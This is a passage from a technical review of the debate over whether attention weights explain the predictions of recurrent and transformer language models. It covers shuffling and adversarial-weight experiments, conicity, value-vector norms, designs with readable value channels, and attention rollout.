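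The low correlations may exaggerate the disagreement, because Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including the many pairs in which neither word matters. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise affects the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, which is much higher on nearly all tasks. Mohankumar and colleagues instead used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the words with large values. For an ordinary LSTM on 20 Newsgroups, they measured a correlation of 0.72 between attention and gradients. Attention may therefore pick out the same few words as the gradient but rank the rest differently. But the Pearson correlation was only 0.19 for detecting paraphrases and 0.16 for the second bAbI task.

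A more basic objection is that low agreement doesn't show which measure is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites later work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of importance measures and argued that agreement is therefore not a valid test. This is a good argument against treating gradients as the standard, but it is weaker against leave-one-out, which measures an actual change in the model's output.

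### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights change a trained model's prediction. They held the model's states fixed and randomly shuffled the weights among the words, 100 times per text. For the "waste" review, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling caused almost no change in the prediction.

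They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals without changing the output by more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). On many texts, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of weights came close to its maximum of 0.69. The main exception was the Diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary reveal the diagnosis.

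The arithmetic of a two-way classifier makes such alternatives easy to find. Let h_t be the state for word t, α_t its attention weight and θ the weights of the output layer. Leaving out a constant, the prediction is

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\left(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)=\sigma\left(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\right),\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. Each word therefore contributes a single score s_t, and the model averages these scores. Suppose the states for "waste" and "was" both have a score of −4.6. Any division of attention between them then gives σ(−4.6), or about 0.01. The word "was" isn't negative, but an LSTM's state for it can be, because that state also holds information about the rest of the review.

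The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so its attention weights can still change in 177 independent ways if they must sum to one and leave the output the same. Alternative weights are therefore unsurprising, and we learn little about any particular model from the fact that they exist. How far Jain and Wallace could move the weights is more informative.

How much this matters depends on how a reader interprets the heat map. The model did compute its verdict with a large weight on "waste", but it did not need to attend to that word to reach the verdict. People usually want an explanation to identify what the model needed. Jain and Wallace therefore conclude that nobody can say the model made its prediction *because* it attended to certain inputs. They also acknowledge that the trained attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights, and that a text can contain several sufficient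 reasons for the same verdict.

### Erasing weights until the decision changes

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the states by their importance to the output. It did not test what information each state carries about the original words. The classifiers sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the star ratings of reviews. Some had one attention layer over all words. Others first combined words into sentences and then attended to the sentences. For these, Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer.

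They set one or more weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, erasing the largest leaves 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, deleting half of the attention would make the output artificially small.

In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, erasing the most-attended sentence changed the decision in only 9 to 14 percent of test cases, depending on the dataset. Erasing a random sentence changed it much less often, so the highest weight usually marks a more important state. A text may also contain several sentences that are each enough to support the decision, so that erasing any one of them cannot change it.

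Serrano and Smith therefore erased states one after another, starting with the highest attention weight, and counted how many they had to erase before the decision changed. With a good ranking, this number should be small. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. Attention usually beat the random ranking, but in all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In the recurrent models with one attention layer over all words, they often had to erase a large fraction of the states. The words that stood out in the heat map were often not enough to account for the decision, which also depended on many states with tiny weights.

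The encoder again made a large difference. Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word with only two neighbours on either side, and sooner still without an encoder. With no encoder, attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for the averaging encoder and suggests that an LSTM spreads the evidence for a decision over many states.

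### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had constructed these weights separately for each text, without changing the parts of the model that compute attention, so no single model had learned to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on LSTM classifiers.

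In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether each task needs attention. They retrained each classifier with equal weights on all words and compared F1 scores. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The score fell more on Anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and Diabetes (0.775 to 0.706). Shuffling the weights on AG News therefore shows little about attention in general, because a classifier can score almost as well there without learning meaningful weights.

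They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary without adversarial training. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, they varied a good deal for summaries of patients without the disease, which makes the adversarial differences there less impressive.

Another test used the weights to guide a simpler model. Wiegreffe and Pinter removed the LSTM, processed each word separately, and made the model average the words with weights taken from elsewhere. If an LSTM's weights identify informative words, they should help a model that can't see any context.

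The last test trained a complete adversarial model, which had to match the original model's predictions while attending elsewhere. For each text, its loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where a is the adversary and b the original. TVD is the difference between their predicted probabilities, and KL measures how different their attention weights are. A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. Such models exist. On Diabetes, one reached the original's F1 score of 0.775 with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 from its attention weights, and on IMDB another scored 0.906 with the same divergence. But the weights could not move as far as Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested without a larger change in the predictions.

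Wiegreffe and Pinter then used an adversary's weights to guide the simple model. The table gives F1 scores, and the last column is the adversarial LSTM's own score.

| Dataset | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights | Adversarial LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.690 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
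| SST | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.815 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.905 |

The original weights guide the simple model well on every dataset, even better than weights it learned for itself. The adversary's weights mostly guide it poorly. On Anemia they work as well as the original weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to a skewed dataset with a few telltale words, and to an adversary whose weights stayed closer to the original's. IMDB provides cleaner evidence than Diabetes, where the result looks dramatic but the adversary was itself a worse classifier, at 0.690 against 0.775. On IMDB, the adversary classified reviews as well as the original did, yet the simple model did worse with its weights than with none.

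Ordinary training therefore tends to put weight on informative words, but this doesn't show that the weights faithfully explain the LSTM's predictions. The adversarial LSTM classified IMDB reviews just as well with its own weights, presumably because its states carry information from other words. The guide test measures whether the weights are useful to a different model that has no such states.

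Wiegreffe and Pinter's best-known point is that attention provides "an explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second one doesn't refute the first. They limit this to cases where an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision. Several such accounts can coexist, and people have to judge how convincing each is. If an explanation has to describe how the model links inputs to outputs, they accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for a single explanation is well defined. They write that their own adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants one true account from attention weights. The two teams disagree less about the experiments than their papers' titles suggest. Pruthi and colleagues showed that researchers can also train a model so that its attention weights mislead an auditor, and Bastings and Filippova cite work of this kind.

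People still use this argument to justify heat maps. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) relies on it for a model that highlights sentences in legal cases. But it also checks how the predictions change without the most-attended sentences, which provides evidence that merely calling attention "an explanation" does not.

### Tasks that depend on attention

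In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that both sides had focused on tasks where attention has little effect on predictions. They replaced the learned weights with equal ones, either in both training and testing or only in testing. The table shows BLEU for translation and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Learned weights | Change with equal weights throughout | Change with equal weights in testing only |
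|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| News topics (AG News) | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| Question answering (first bAbI task) | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 |
| Translation of image captions | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by what the weights depend on. In a classifier with one input text, the attention layer computes each word's score from that word's state alone. They say the layer acts as a gate that only scales each state up or down, and conclude that its weights don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. When a model compares two texts, the weights on one text also depend on the other.

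The collapse on inference comes from the design of these models. The classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's states, and the second sentence can affect the result only through the weights. Equal weights therefore remove all information about the second sentence, and accuracy falls to 33.9 percent, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. The result shows that attention is necessary in this design, but not that the weight on any single word explains the answer. Translation is a fairer test because the model still receives the average of the source sentence when the weights are equal. Even after retraining, equal weights lower its BLEU score by a third.

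The gate argument also can't fully explain why attention fails on single texts. Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder uses the same kind of attention on the same single-text tasks, but its weights agree much better with gradients. Serrano and Smith's models without an encoder provide similar evidence. The mixing of information in the recurrent states seems to matter at least as much as the number of input texts.

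### Making the states differ so that the weights matter

Mohankumar and colleagues traced the problem to how similar the states are to each other. An attention layer outputs a weighted average, and if all the states are nearly the same, every average of them is nearly the same too. They measured this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all states:

$$\text{conicity}(H)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos\left(h_i,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}h_j\right)$$

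For example, if two words have the states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their conicity is 0.995. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an output of (1, 0.08), and swapping them gives (1, −0.08), which is hardly different. With the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the conicity is 0.71, and swapping the same weights changes the output from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9).

Mohankumar and colleagues measured conicities between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. They tried two ways to lower conicity. The *orthogonal LSTM* removes the part of each new state that points along the mean of the earlier states. The *diversity LSTM* leaves the network unchanged but adds the conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss, so that training makes the states less similar.

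| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM, accuracy (conicity) | Diversity LSTM, accuracy (conicity) | Orthogonal LSTM, accuracy (conicity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 (0.68) | 80.0 (0.20) | 80.1 (0.28) |
| IMDB | 89.5 (0.69) | 88.5 (0.08) | 88.7 (0.18) |
| Diabetes | 92.3 (0.61) | 92.0 (0.08) | 87.1 (0.12) |
| Paraphrases | 78.7 (0.59) | 78.4 (0.04) | 78.6 (0.33) |
| First bAbI task | 99.1 (0.56) | 100.0 (0.07) | 99.9 (0.22) |
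| Questions about CNN articles | 63.1 (0.45) | 58.2 (0.06) | 54.3 (0.07) |

The diversity LSTM lost little accuracy on most tasks, but about five points on questions about CNN articles. Its attention weights did better on nearly all the tests that ordinary LSTMs had failed. Shuffling them changed the output substantially, and erasing states in order of attention changed decisions after fewer erasures. Their Pearson correlation with gradients rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp reviews, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI inference. The share of attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6 to 3.1 percent, and annotators preferred the new heat maps.

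Mohankumar and colleagues also looked for the shortest selection of words from which each model could still classify a text. On SST, the ordinary LSTM gave the selected words 35 percent of its attention, and the diversity LSTM gave them 62 percent, although its selections were shorter.

This is the debate's most constructive result for building interpretable models, because whether attention weights explain anything depends partly on the rest of the network, which a designer can change. Li and colleagues constrained only the attention weights, while Mohankumar and colleagues constrained only the states that the weights average. Constraining the states doesn't make explanations unique, however, because a two-way classifier still reduces each state to one score, and two very different states can have the same score. Moving attention from one to the other then changes the layer's output vector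 but not the prediction.

A different method produced results more favorable to attention in ordinary LSTMs. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information the states at each rank of attention carry about the model's output. With an LSTM and additive attention (the type used in most of the experiments above), states with higher weights consistently carried more information, but the ranking became unreliable when the weights were close together. Scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use, tracked the informative states less well. Like Serrano and Smith's test, this method evaluates states and doesn't show which words their information came from.

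### What the results imply for transformers

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) says that the direct use of attention weights as explanations is still debated. Some of the 2019 findings also apply to transformers because they follow from the arithmetic of averaging, while others need to be retested.

The argument that the weights are not unique also applies to BERT on long texts. Each BERT head averages value vectors of 64 numbers. In a 512-token text, any alternative weights for a token must sum to one and produce the same 64 output numbers. These 65 constraints on 512 weights leave at least 447 independent ways to change the weights without affecting anything the model computes afterwards. For texts of 65 tokens or fewer, the argument does not guarantee that alternatives exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies, because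 a head's queries and keys may never produce the alternative weights.

The warning about mixed states also applies from the second layer onwards, so a high weight on the position of "waste" is not necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

The finding that shuffled weights hardly matter does not hold for transformers. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT, adding one layer at a time, performance fell substantially, even on sentiment classification. They did the same with a translation transformer, and performance fell most when they shuffled the attention that links the translation to the source sentence. They did not retrain either model after shuffling, though, and retraining removed most of the performance loss in the recurrent IMDB classifier.

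*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* applies a counterpart of the equal-weights test to transformers, using constant attention tables, and reports a more moderate result. Hassid, Peng and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of each frozen model. Using constant tables in every head of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa lowered scores by 8 percent on average over six tasks, and using them in half of the heads had little effect. The loss varied by task. For the smaller RoBERTa, accuracy on sentiment fell from 0.91 to 0.87 and the score for tagging parts of speech stayed at 0.93, but the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's criterion, attention tables could help to explain a grammaticality judgement but hardly a part-of-speech tag. Models that initially performed better lost more, so this 2022 result may understate how much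 stronger models depend on attention that varies with the text.

Attention weights are also limited in both kinds of model because they are never negative. In one review that Vashishth and colleagues cite, the writer calls a film great and adds that it is "too bad" it isn't available on home video. The words "great", "too" and "bad" get the highest weights, although "great" suggests a positive verdict and "too bad" a negative one. Suppose "great" has a weight of 0.5 and a score of 4, and "bad" has a weight of 0.4 and a score of −2. They contribute 2 and −0.8 to the verdict, but a heat map of the weights shows them as nearly equal reasons for it.

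In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether attention highlights evidence against a prediction as if it were evidence for it. They removed the input with the highest weight and counted a failure if the model became more confident in its prediction. Raw attention weights failed more often than other explanation methods, and multiplying them by their gradients considerably reduced the failures. Liu and colleagues used recurrent and convolutional models for text, and transformers only for questions about images, so the failure rate could be different for transformer language models.

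None of this directly contradicts Li and colleagues' claims for built-in patterns. Those claims concern what kind of token a head may draw on, not which words caused a particular prediction. But if a user sees "photo" attending to "photo" and concludes that the summariser picked a sentence because it repeats the word, they are making the claim that Jain and Wallace tested, and the built-in rule doesn't make it true.

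In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested whether the attention weights of a transformer's heads can predict the effect of removing words when each head counts separately. They wanted to identify which parts of a prompt a language model had used for its answer. The usual shortcut, averaging the attention weights over all heads, gave poor results for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, although earlier work had found it effective for some other models. One likely reason is that many heads are attention sinks, which Sok and colleagues could remove individually with almost no effect.

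Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead gave each head h in each layer ℓ a coefficient θ, and scored a passage s by

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where Attn is the head's average attention to that passage while the model writes its answer. To learn the coefficients, they blocked random parts of the prompt, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, and measured how the probability of the model's original answer changed. They then tested the scores on new examples. In Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, the scores predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that run many new removal experiments for every answer. Coefficients learned on a general dataset worked nearly as well as those learned for the task at hand.

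In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the model's answer, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. All three heads produce tables of weights that a person could interpret, but nothing in the tables shows which head to trust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed the equivalent of 64,000 runs of the model to find out which. Their result is good evidence that some heads' weights reliably indicate what a transformer uses, provided someone has first checked those heads by intervening in the model.

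## What a head moves: the values behind the pattern

Li and colleagues' rules constrain which tokens a head attends to, but its values are still learned in training. Two heads with the same attention pattern can therefore have opposite effects on a model's output. Most work on values measures them in trained models, but one recent project attempts to build values that people can read.

### Two circuits in one head

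Elhage and colleagues divide each head into a query-key circuit, which determines where the head looks, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it writes. In a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks, each circuit is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\underbrace{W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E}_{\text{query-key}}\qquad\qquad \underbrace{W_U W_O W_V W_E}_{\text{output-value}}$$

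W_E turns tokens into vectors, and W_U turns the final vector at each position into a score for every possible next token. An entry in the query-key table is the attention score for one token attending to another. An entry in the output-value table is how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of a possible next token.

Suppose a head raises the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Both "in" and "at" have to attend to "keep", and the head takes the same information from "keep" in both cases, so it also raises the score of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their small models. Someone who saw only that "in" attends to "keep" could not have predicted these errors.

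"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found that 10 of the 12 heads in its one-layer model mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next. This finding is based on the eigenvalues of the output-value tables, which the paper calls an imperfect summary. Some heads in other models have the opposite sign and mostly attend to the current token, which may delete information from the residual stream. The description "attends to itself" could therefore fit both a head that preserves a word and one that erases it.

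Researchers can study the two circuits separately. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once to record its attention patterns, then again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has no feed-forward networks, the output of the second run is a sum of contributions from the tokens, apart from a rescaling step. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's output-value table has 2.5 billion entries, so a researcher can look up any entry but can't read the whole table.

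### Measuring how much each token contributes

A simpler approach is to measure only the size of each contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, take the length of the weighted vector that a head moves from token j to token i:

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\|,\qquad f(x)=(xW_V+b_V)\,W_O$$

Here α_ij is the attention weight, and f applies the head's value path, including a constant vector b_V learned in training.

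Suppose a separator has a weight of 0.9 and a transformed value f(x) of (0.1, 0), while the word "photo" has a weight of 0.1 and a transformed value of (3, 4). The two values have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The separator contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "photo" contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, more than five times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues similarly found that separators in BERT contribute little despite their high weights, using the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had prepared. The higher a separator's weight, the shorter its transformed value tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that attending to a separator is a way for a head to do nothing.

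The correction is smaller for most other tokens. Within a head, the length of the transformed value f(x) typically varied by about 22 percent around its average, although in one head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Rarer words had longer transformed values, with a rank correlation of 0.75, while attention weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was (0.06). Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly through their shorter transformed values, which an attention table leaves out.

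The same measure improved word alignment, the task of matching each word of a translation to its source word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English. For each English word, they then picked the German word with either the highest attention weight or the longest weighted value. The table gives the error rate against human alignments for the best layer.

| Measure | Source word matched to the next English word | Source word matched to the latest English word |
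|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Length of the weighted value | 41.4 | 25.0 |

The columns differ because a decoder reads the latest word it has written, such as "a", while it works out the next one, such as "student". Heads in earlier layers mostly attended to "ein", the source of "a", and heads in later layers to "Schüler", the source of "student". Including the values lowered the error by 5 to 6 points, mainly because markers such as the end of the sentence were no longer chosen for their attention weight alone. Matching the source word to the latest English word, rather than the next one, lowered the error by 16 to 18 points. Much of the apparent noise in transformer alignments came from comparing the attention with the wrong English word. The lowest error, 25.0, is between the errors of two standard alignment programs, 28.4 and 21.0.

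### What length leaves out

Elhage and colleagues adopted the idea for their diagrams, multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), by the original team of Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, extends the analysis to the rest of the attention layer and estimates how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens.

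| What the estimate includes | Average share from other tokens in BERT |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and values | 85.2% |
| Also the token's existing vector | 22.3% |
| Also the rescaling step | 18.8% |

The vector a token already has in the residual stream is, on average, much larger than what the heads add to it. Kobayashi et al. suggest that this is why Michel et al. and Kovaleva et al. could disable many heads with little damage. But the average may understate attention's role in predictions, because BERT took relatively more from other tokens where it had to fill in a missing word, and small additions can accumulate over 12 layers.

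Length also ignores direction. Two tokens with transformed values of (3, 4) and (−3, −4) have the same length, so they appear equally important, but with equal weights they cancel out. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) shows that signs matter in an ordinary language model. He amplified single value channels, which are the individual numbers in a head's value vector, and checked whether the tokens that each channel should promote became more likely. They did in 88 to 91 percent of trials when he accounted for the sign of the channel's value, but in only 47 to 49 percent, about chance, when he ignored it. A channel's value changes sign with the context, and a negative value lowers the scores of the tokens that a positive one raises.

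Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, keep the directions by splitting the output-value matrix into separate parts:

$$W_OW_V\,x=\sum_k \sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x)\,u_k$$

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. A token contributes strongly only if its vector lines up with an input direction whose strength is not close to zero. Cho and colleagues studied ten models, from BERT to one with 32 billion parameters. They also estimated how much information each of 800 words carries by inserting it into 150 questions and measuring how far it shifted the model's answers. Words with more specific meanings, such as "Newton" rather than "he", lined up better with the input directions. This agrees with the finding that rare words have longer values in BERT, and suggests why they do. But the directions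 still need labels, which Cho and colleagues obtain with an automated tool after training.

### Values that are readable by design

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, instead changes the value itself, by passing it through a sigmoid:

$$V=\sigma(XW_V)$$

Each of a head's 64 value channels now holds a number between 0 and 1 for every token. A reader can treat each channel as a detector for something, such as words that refer to people, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. The queries, keys, attention weights and output matrix work as before, and the change adds no parameters.

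For each channel, the head takes a weighted average of the detector's readings over the tokens it attends to. If a token with a weight of 0.9 has a reading of 0.02 and a token with a weight of 0.1 has a reading of 0.98, the result is 0.018 + 0.098, or about 0.12. The weights and readings are never negative, so the result can't be either. Unlike an ordinary channel, each channel therefore always pushes the residual stream in the same direction.

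In a second, logical design, each channel combines two detectors, a and b, as either ab ("a and b") or a(1 − b) ("a but not b"). If a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, then ab = 0.18 and a(1 − b) = 0.72.

A sigmoid alone would allow every channel to stay near 0.5, so Oskin adds two penalties to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}+\lambda_s\sum|v|+\lambda_c\sum v(1-v)$$

A sparsity penalty keeps a detector off unless turning it on improves prediction. A crispness penalty favours definite readings, because it is largest at a reading of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. The sparsity penalty would achieve nothing in an ordinary head, because training could lower it without changing the head's behaviour by dividing all the values by ten and multiplying the output matrix by ten. But with a sigmoid, the only way to lower a reading is to turn the detector down.

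Oskin first tried to make a head's output readable by tying it to the vocabulary, so that anyone could list the words the head promotes. But training produced a constant output that raised the scores of words common in every text, because this was enough to lower the loss. The value no longer depended on the text, so the head detected nothing, even though its output was easy to decode. In the later design, training sets the output matrix without the vocabulary constraint, and people read what a channel responds to instead of what it writes.

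### How readable the channels became

Oskin trained 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. A channel was called selective if more than half of its readings were within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and their variance across tokens was at least 0.003. A channel with lower variance counts as constant. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Value design (penalties) | Heads using it | Selective channels | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
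|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 25.4% | 109.4 |
| Single detectors (both) | Half | 57% | 25.7% | 112.5 |
| Single detectors (both) | All | 59% | 23.1% | 146.2 |
| Logical (sparsity) | Half | 60% | 27.3% | 94.4 |
| Logical (both) | Half | 38% | 24.8% | 106.2 |
| Logical (crispness) | All | 56% | 23.7% | 144.4 |

Oskin reports that 44 to 62 percent of channels became selective, excluding the logical designs trained with both penalties. In those designs, the sparsity penalty pushed both detectors towards 0, so they were rarely on together and many channels became constant.

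He also describes the models' language-model quality as on a par with the ordinary model's. That is fair for most of the models with half of their heads changed, and scores on a grammar test stayed within 0.03 of the baseline throughout. The claim is less convincing for models with every head changed. Each result comes from a single training run, but Oskin later trained an ordinary model of similar design with several random seeds for *Through the Looking Glass*. The five runs that trained properly scored between 24.8 and 27.4 percent on LAMBADA. All six models with readable values in every head and an ordinary feed-forward network scored below that range, so using readable values in every head probably lowers quality slightly.

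The selective count is also weak evidence of meaning. A channel that switched on for an arbitrary set of words would count as selective, and the crispness penalty directly rewards part of the definition. Examples of what the channels respond to are better evidence. One channel in layer 6 responded most to "body", "mind", "love", "point" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "her", "users" and "politicians". But a third responded to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not". About half of the selective channels had a clear meaning and the rest had several, so a person could name roughly a quarter of all channels.

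Constraining some heads can also destabilise the others. A model with nine single-detector heads and three ordinary ones in each layer failed to train, although models with six or twelve single-detector heads per layer succeeded. In the layers where training broke down, the ordinary heads wrote vectors 100 to 200 times as large as those of the single-detector heads, whose outputs are bounded. Oskin's explanation is that the three ordinary heads had to carry everything the other nine couldn't represent.

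### The combined model

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, had already built feed-forward units from the same "and" and "but not" operations. When he combined them with the logical attention heads, LAMBADA scores stayed between 24.5 and 26.6 percent. After a second pass through the training data, the ordinary model scored 27.5 percent, slightly higher than two combined models at 26.4 and 26.2 percent.

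Attention became less readable in the combined models. Only 30 to 35 percent of value channels were selective, and 64 to 69 percent were constant. In the model Oskin examined head by head, almost no channels were selective in the early layers, compared with 87 to 88 percent in layers 8 and 9. He suggests that feed-forward units take over the simple, local work of the early layers. This explanation is plausible but untested.

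If a channel is constant, with the reading c for every token, its weighted average is also c because the attention weights sum to one. The attention pattern therefore has no effect on that channel's output. An early head whose channels were all constant could attend only to the previous token and still pass on no information about it.

Oskin also used a combined model to explain a single prediction. The model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", and the largest contributions to that word's score came from feed-forward units that promote superlatives and negations. The top unit contributed 2.14, while no attention head contributed more than 0.77. He named these units by the words they promote because it was less clear what they detect. A readable design was supposed to make this kind of interpretation after training unnecessary.

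In a follow-up, Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, traced part of the problem to the crispness penalty. For a channel with mean μ, the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)]=\mu(1-\mu)-\text{variance}$$

A detector that is fully on for half the tokens has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A channel that is always off also has a penalty of zero, and training can reach that state more easily. Oskin therefore added a penalty for channels whose variance falls below 0.003. In a fully logical model, the added penalty raised the share of selective attention channels from 20 to 45 percent, and a change to the feed-forward units then raised it to 50 percent.

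The new penalty uses the same variance threshold as the definition of a selective channel, so the higher count is partly a result of training for it. Many channels sit just above the threshold, and Oskin warns that the count can swing by tens of points during training. The number of heads with a clear meaning is more informative. In the deeper half of the model, 78 percent of channels were selective, but only 18 of 72 heads had a clear meaning. The result again comes from one run of a 125-million-parameter model, so nobody knows whether it would hold at larger sizes.

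### What a patterned head would need

Neither Li and colleagues nor Oskin combined constrained attention weights with readable values, but the two would probably complement each other. When a head averages over several tokens, a result of 0.12 on a channel could come from a strong reading on a token with little weight or a weak reading on a token with a lot. If the head's weights are fixed on the previous token, its output on the channel is exactly that token's reading, so a reader could describe the channel as showing whether the previous word refers to people.

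A same-word head would be harder to interpret even with readable values. In the first layer, the vectors of two occurrences of "photo" differ only in position, so the second occurrence adds little information beyond its position. An average of ten nearly identical values is about the same as an average of two. The head therefore doesn't directly count how often a word occurs, although Li and colleagues suspected that word frequency was behind their gains in summarisation. In later layers, each occurrence also carries information from its surroundings, and the head's contribution depends on which of that information its values carry.

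Readable values would still explain only half of the value path, because training sets the output matrix freely. A channel that detects people could raise the score of "they", lower the score of "it", or write something that only a later layer uses. A researcher would have to measure what the channel writes and whether it is large enough to matter next to the token's existing vector.

Attempts to edit ordinary models also suggest that pattern and value need to be specified together. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin tried to install rules like "after word A, predict word B" in a single component. By his criteria, 32 percent of edits to feed-forward units succeeded, but only 10 percent of edits to value channels did, because the head averaged the edited value with those of other tokens. Edits to attention worked better when he also changed the scores so that the head attended to the right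 word.

The most direct test of a patterned head would be to hold its attention weights fixed, switch off one named channel and check whether the model's output changes in the way the name implies. This test isn't yet possible on Li and colleagues' heads because their channels have no names.

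## How heads combine across layers, and why one head's pattern can mislead

Even a head with fixed weights and named value channels would read whatever earlier layers have written at each position. From the second layer onwards, a head that attends to the position of "photo" may therefore pick up information from other words too. Li and colleagues put a same-word head in every layer of their small summariser, but only the first-layer head is certain to draw on the words it appears to link.

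### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a correction called attention rollout. They treat each attention weight as the share of information that moves between two positions, and follow these shares down to the input. Because a token also keeps its existing vector, they average each layer's attention table W with the identity matrix I, and then multiply the tables of all L layers:

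$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I,\qquad R = A_L\cdots A_2A_1$$

Suppose a two-layer model reads "keys near cabinet" and has to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. In layer 1, "near" attends only to "keys". In layer 2, "cabinet" attends only to "near". All other attention goes from a token to itself. Then

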